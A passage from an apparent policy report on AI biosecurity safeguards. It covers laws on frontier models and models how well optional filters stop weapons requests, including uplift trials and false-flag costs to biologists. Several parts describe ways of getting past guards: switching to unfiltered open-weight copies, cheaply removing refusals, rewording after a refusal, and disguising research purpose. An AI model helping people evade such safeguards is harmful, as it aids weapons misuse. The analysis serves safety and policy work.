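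OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. A developer that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its safeguards are adequate.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition covers making a model available for others to use, copy or modify. Before deploying a new model, these large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they review whether their safeguards are adequate.

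The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety or specify how much credit an optional classifier deserves. A developer could count the classifier if it did so consistently with its own framework, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that promised customers and regulators a filtered model but published unfiltered weights would be taking a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

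SB 53 also uses a different baseline from Reflection. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion can therefore cover an answer that is also in a textbook, but not one that is otherwise available only from another company's chatbot. An assessment that compared a model only with other open-weight models would be weaker under this definition, although the developer could still point to the practical obstacles to building a weapon.

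New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose only adequate safeguard was an optional classifier might have struggled to meet that standard. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the ban with duties to publish a framework and report incidents.

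Some of the developers discussed here may fall outside these laws. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors added more, perhaps enough to pass the EU's threshold but probably not California's. Capability is only loosely related to computation, so a model can have expert-level biological knowledge without triggering the laws' main duties.

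Operators have even fewer obligations. In the EU, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model generally has to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but this doesn't require it to screen weapons requests. Under the Commission's guidelines, an operator who modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. In California and New York, the duties apply to companies that trained the model, so they don't cover a host that only runs it.

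A host may still be liable under general negligence law, and criminal law forbids knowingly helping someone build a weapon. But these rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. If lawmakers wanted more hosted models to have a guard, they could require large hosts to run a tested weapons filter and report its error rates, much as they already require developers to publish safety frameworks. Like a licence term, this duty would be much easier to enforce against a large host than against someone running the same weights at home.

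## Which misusers an optional filter could stop

The calculation for release decisions can also compare different kinds of misuser. The share of misuse attempts that an optional filter stops is

stopped = c × r × (1 − s)

where c replaces g as the share of attempts that go through guarded deployments, r is still recall, and s is the share of blocked users who move to an unguarded copy.

Suppose half of all attempts go through guarded deployments and half of the blocked users switch. With a recall of 24%, which gpt-oss-safeguard reached on LatchBio's hidden hazards, the filter stops 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.5, or 6% of attempts. With Llama Guard 4's recall of 76%, it stops 19%. If every blocked user switches, the filter stops no attempts, regardless of recall. The table keeps c at 0.5 and adds a recall of 97%, gpt-oss-safeguard's result on plainly worded weapons requests.

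| Recall | Nobody switches | Half switch | 90% switch | Everybody switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | 6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 76% | 38% | 19% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 97% | 49% | 24% | 4.9% | 0% |

Improving a guard helps much less when most blocked users switch. Raising recall from 24% to 76% stops another 13% of attempts if half of blocked users switch, but less than 3% if nine in ten do.

Researchers have directly tested only recall, and the right figure for it depends on how openly people ask. The value of c is a guess. It is probably lower for misuse than for ordinary use, because some misusers will choose an unguarded deployment from the start.

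The value of s is also a guess. Ten of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared refused at most 35.9% of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts. A blocked user therefore has many alternatives, but the comparison doesn't show how many blocked users would switch to one. Someone blocked by a host of an open-weight model can even get the same model elsewhere, whereas a closed service's blocked users have to settle for a different one.

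### What help novices seek

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading AI models, and the others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, novices without it 10%, and experts without it 31%.

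Of the novices with AI, 93.5% used it for research and 80.5% asked it for direct answers to key questions. They most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help, followed by finding information. AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for those tasks, so there was less for a model to find.

In one trial of laboratory work, however, novices with AI did no better overall than those without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that model steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. The novices with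 AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images for the models to analyse. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so it is unclear how many of the prompts a classifier would have flagged. But any biology student might ask why cells are dying. A classifier may flag a novice's initial request for a weapon and then allow hundreds of later questions about technique.

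A user the formula counts as "stopped" is blocked and doesn't switch, so they lose the model's help but can carry on with videos and search engines. Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that estimate, taking AI away would cut a person's chance of success by about 30%, so a filter that stopped 19% of attempts would reduce the number of successful attempts by less than 6%. The interval includes no effect, and at its upper end the reduction would be about 12%.

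Newer models probably help more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers studies with human participants since 2023, lists a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift and a later one that measured 2.53 times uplift for Claude Opus 4. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the eight-week trial. Of the 77 novices with AI, only 29 started the DNA assembly task with the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Wrong advice from the models and a lack of laboratory skill had therefore both held people back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a working filter would now prevent more uplift than it would have in 2025.

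### Three kinds of misuser

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* rates an attacker's skill with AI separately from their knowledge of the weapons field. People at the lowest level of AI skill type prompts into existing services, and people at the next level run a model independently. A novice or an expert in biology may be at either level.

The table applies the formula to three people. The recall figures are gpt-oss-safeguard's results on plain requests and hidden hazards. The values of c and s are guesses, and c is 0.5 for all three people so that their results differ only because of recall and s.

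| Misuser | c | r | s | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who uses hosted apps | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Novice who can install a model | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Expert who asks narrow technical questions | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1% |

An optional filter is most likely to stop a novice who uses hosted apps. This person is likely to ask openly and can't remove the filter. But they can switch without learning to install anything, because another app may run the same model unfiltered, so 0.3 could be much too low. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Those models were closed and the tasks were not open requests for weapons, but the figure is a reason not to assume that novices give up at the first refusal.

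Switching is easy for a novice who can install a model. One command starts gpt-oss-20b, and many gaming computers and good laptops have the 16 GB of memory it needs. The largest models are harder to run. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, which would take up about 250 GB even in a compressed 4-bit format, although people can rent suitable machines by the hour.

A smaller model may be good enough for a novice. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, well above the 31% reference for human experts. They included Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for home computers. That test covers single questions, and a small model may do worse at weeks of troubleshooting. Muse Glimmer's refusals would also hinder the novice, unless they downloaded an altered copy.

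According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), specialists are likely to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting support from AI rather than basic competence. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Precise questions are also hard for a guard to recognise as misuse, since they need not mention a weapon.

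Some experts do use hosted services. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biological cases involved researchers whose work could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts. So c is not zero for experts, even though many of them could run a model privately. But Anthropic has a team that investigates its users, which goes well beyond a guard that checks one message at a time. The company also can't see experts who never used its service.

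Organised groups are harder to stop than any of these individuals because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they can pool their skills. Only one member needs to know how to install a model for the whole group to use it.

The share of attempts stopped can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose 70% of attempts come from novices on hosted apps, 20% from novices who can install a model and 10% from experts. With the values in the table, the filter stops about 25% of all attempts. But if an expert's attempt is 100 times as likely to succeed as a novice's, the filter stops only about 3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The mix and the factor of 100 are invented, but the second percentage would probably still be lower with other realistic values, because the people a filter stops most easily are the least capable.

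### Repeated requests

A weapons project would take many questions, so a guard would have many chances to flag one. If the guard's recall is 24% and its verdicts are independent, then over ten hazardous requests it has about a 6% chance (0.76^10) of missing them all and a 94% chance of flagging at least one.

A flag is of little use if it only blocks one answer out of ten. The operator also has to keep records by user, notice the flag and act on it, such as by reviewing the conversation or closing the account. When someone hosts a model themselves, nobody else is there to do this. Even an operator sees only the part of a project that is done on its own service. Zhang and colleagues let their novices use models from several companies side by side, so no single company would have seen all of that work.

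Legitimate users get flagged too. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27.5% of the routine biology tasks, so a biologist who sent ten such requests would have a 96% chance of at least one flag, slightly higher than the misuser's. Investigating everyone with a flag would therefore be pointless. Records would be more useful with Llama Guard 4, which flagged 76% of the hidden hazards and 55% of the routine tasks. If its verdicts were independent, an operator who investigated only people with eight or more flags in ten requests would investigate 56% of the misusers and 10% of the biologists.

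But the verdicts are probably correlated. One person's requests tend to share a subject, a vocabulary and a cover story, so a guard that passes one will probably pass the others. Guards also seem to react to alarming words, such as disease names, and LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* suggests that closed services' filters do much the same. If someone's project involves no such words, ten requests could all pass for that reason.

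Differences in how misusers write can greatly reduce the chance that a guard flags a misuser at least once. Suppose it flags 60% of requests from a quarter of misusers and 12% of requests from the rest. Average recall is still 24%, but the chance of at least one flag in ten requests is 79%, compared with 94% if every misuser were flagged at the same 24% rate. In the extreme case, the guard always flags 24% of misusers and never flags the others, so it is no more likely to catch a misuser in ten requests than in one. People can also change their wording after a refusal, which makes later requests harder to catch.

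### Does friction deter people?

The best argument for an optional filter is that small obstacles put people off. Someone who is curious, angry or showing off may ask a hosted chatbot how to make a weapon, get a refusal and never look for another model. A refusal might also end someone's interest before they form a plan. This is plausible, and it means s is below 1 for at least some people.

Building a biological weapon takes far more persistence than installing a program. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 39 four-hour sessions, a working laboratory and a supply of materials, and about 94% of them still didn't complete the core tasks. Someone prepared to work for months without that support is unlikely to give up because switching to another model takes an afternoon. Most people deterred by that inconvenience would have failed anyway. A crude chemical attack might take much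 less work, so the inconvenience could matter more there, but the trial covered only biology.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that safeguards have to be in the weights themselves, because a determined misuser needs only one unguarded copy. For that person s is 1, and no improvement in the guard changes the result. For casual misusers s can be lower, because friction can deter many of them. Most of the danger can still remain, since it comes mainly from the few who persist.

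Researchers could measure s without involving weapons. They could give novices a harmless but demanding laboratory planning task, have a hosted model refuse to help halfway through, and see how many find another model within a week. Paid volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers, so the result would be more informative about casual misusers than about determined ones.

The way a service blocks people may also affect how many switch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. With current guards this would be a bad idea, because the operator would give false laboratory advice to every legitimate researcher the guard flagged, and some of that advice could be dangerous.

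### The cost to biologists

Even an honest refusal harms legitimate users who receive it by mistake. In the earlier example of a million biology requests, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about 11,500 for each hazardous one it caught. If half of the blocked misusers switch, the service blocks about 23,000 legitimate requests for each hazardous request it stops. That number falls to about 1,150 if only 5% of legitimate requests are as hard to judge as LatchBio's routine tasks.

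Whether blocking one misuse attempt is worth 23,000 wrongly blocked requests depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed. If each wrongly blocked request wastes ten minutes, 23,000 of them waste about two years of one person's working time. If one blocked attempt in a thousand would have led to an attack, preventing one attack takes about 2,000 years of working time. That would be reasonable to prevent a pandemic, but hard to justify if the misuser would have failed anyway or if a more accurate filter could prevent the same attack.

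The filter's refusals would also burden some legitimate users more than others. A large laboratory with its own computing staff can switch to a copy without the filter as easily as a misuser can. Students, small laboratories and hospital staff who depend on a hosted app are more likely to put up with the refusals or stop using the model for that work.

A hosted service can reduce this problem by checking who its users are. An operator could apply a strict threshold to anonymous users and a looser one to people with a confirmed position at a research institution. But verification would not stop a misuser who already holds such a position, and Chan and colleagues identify insiders as a distinct risk for this reason.
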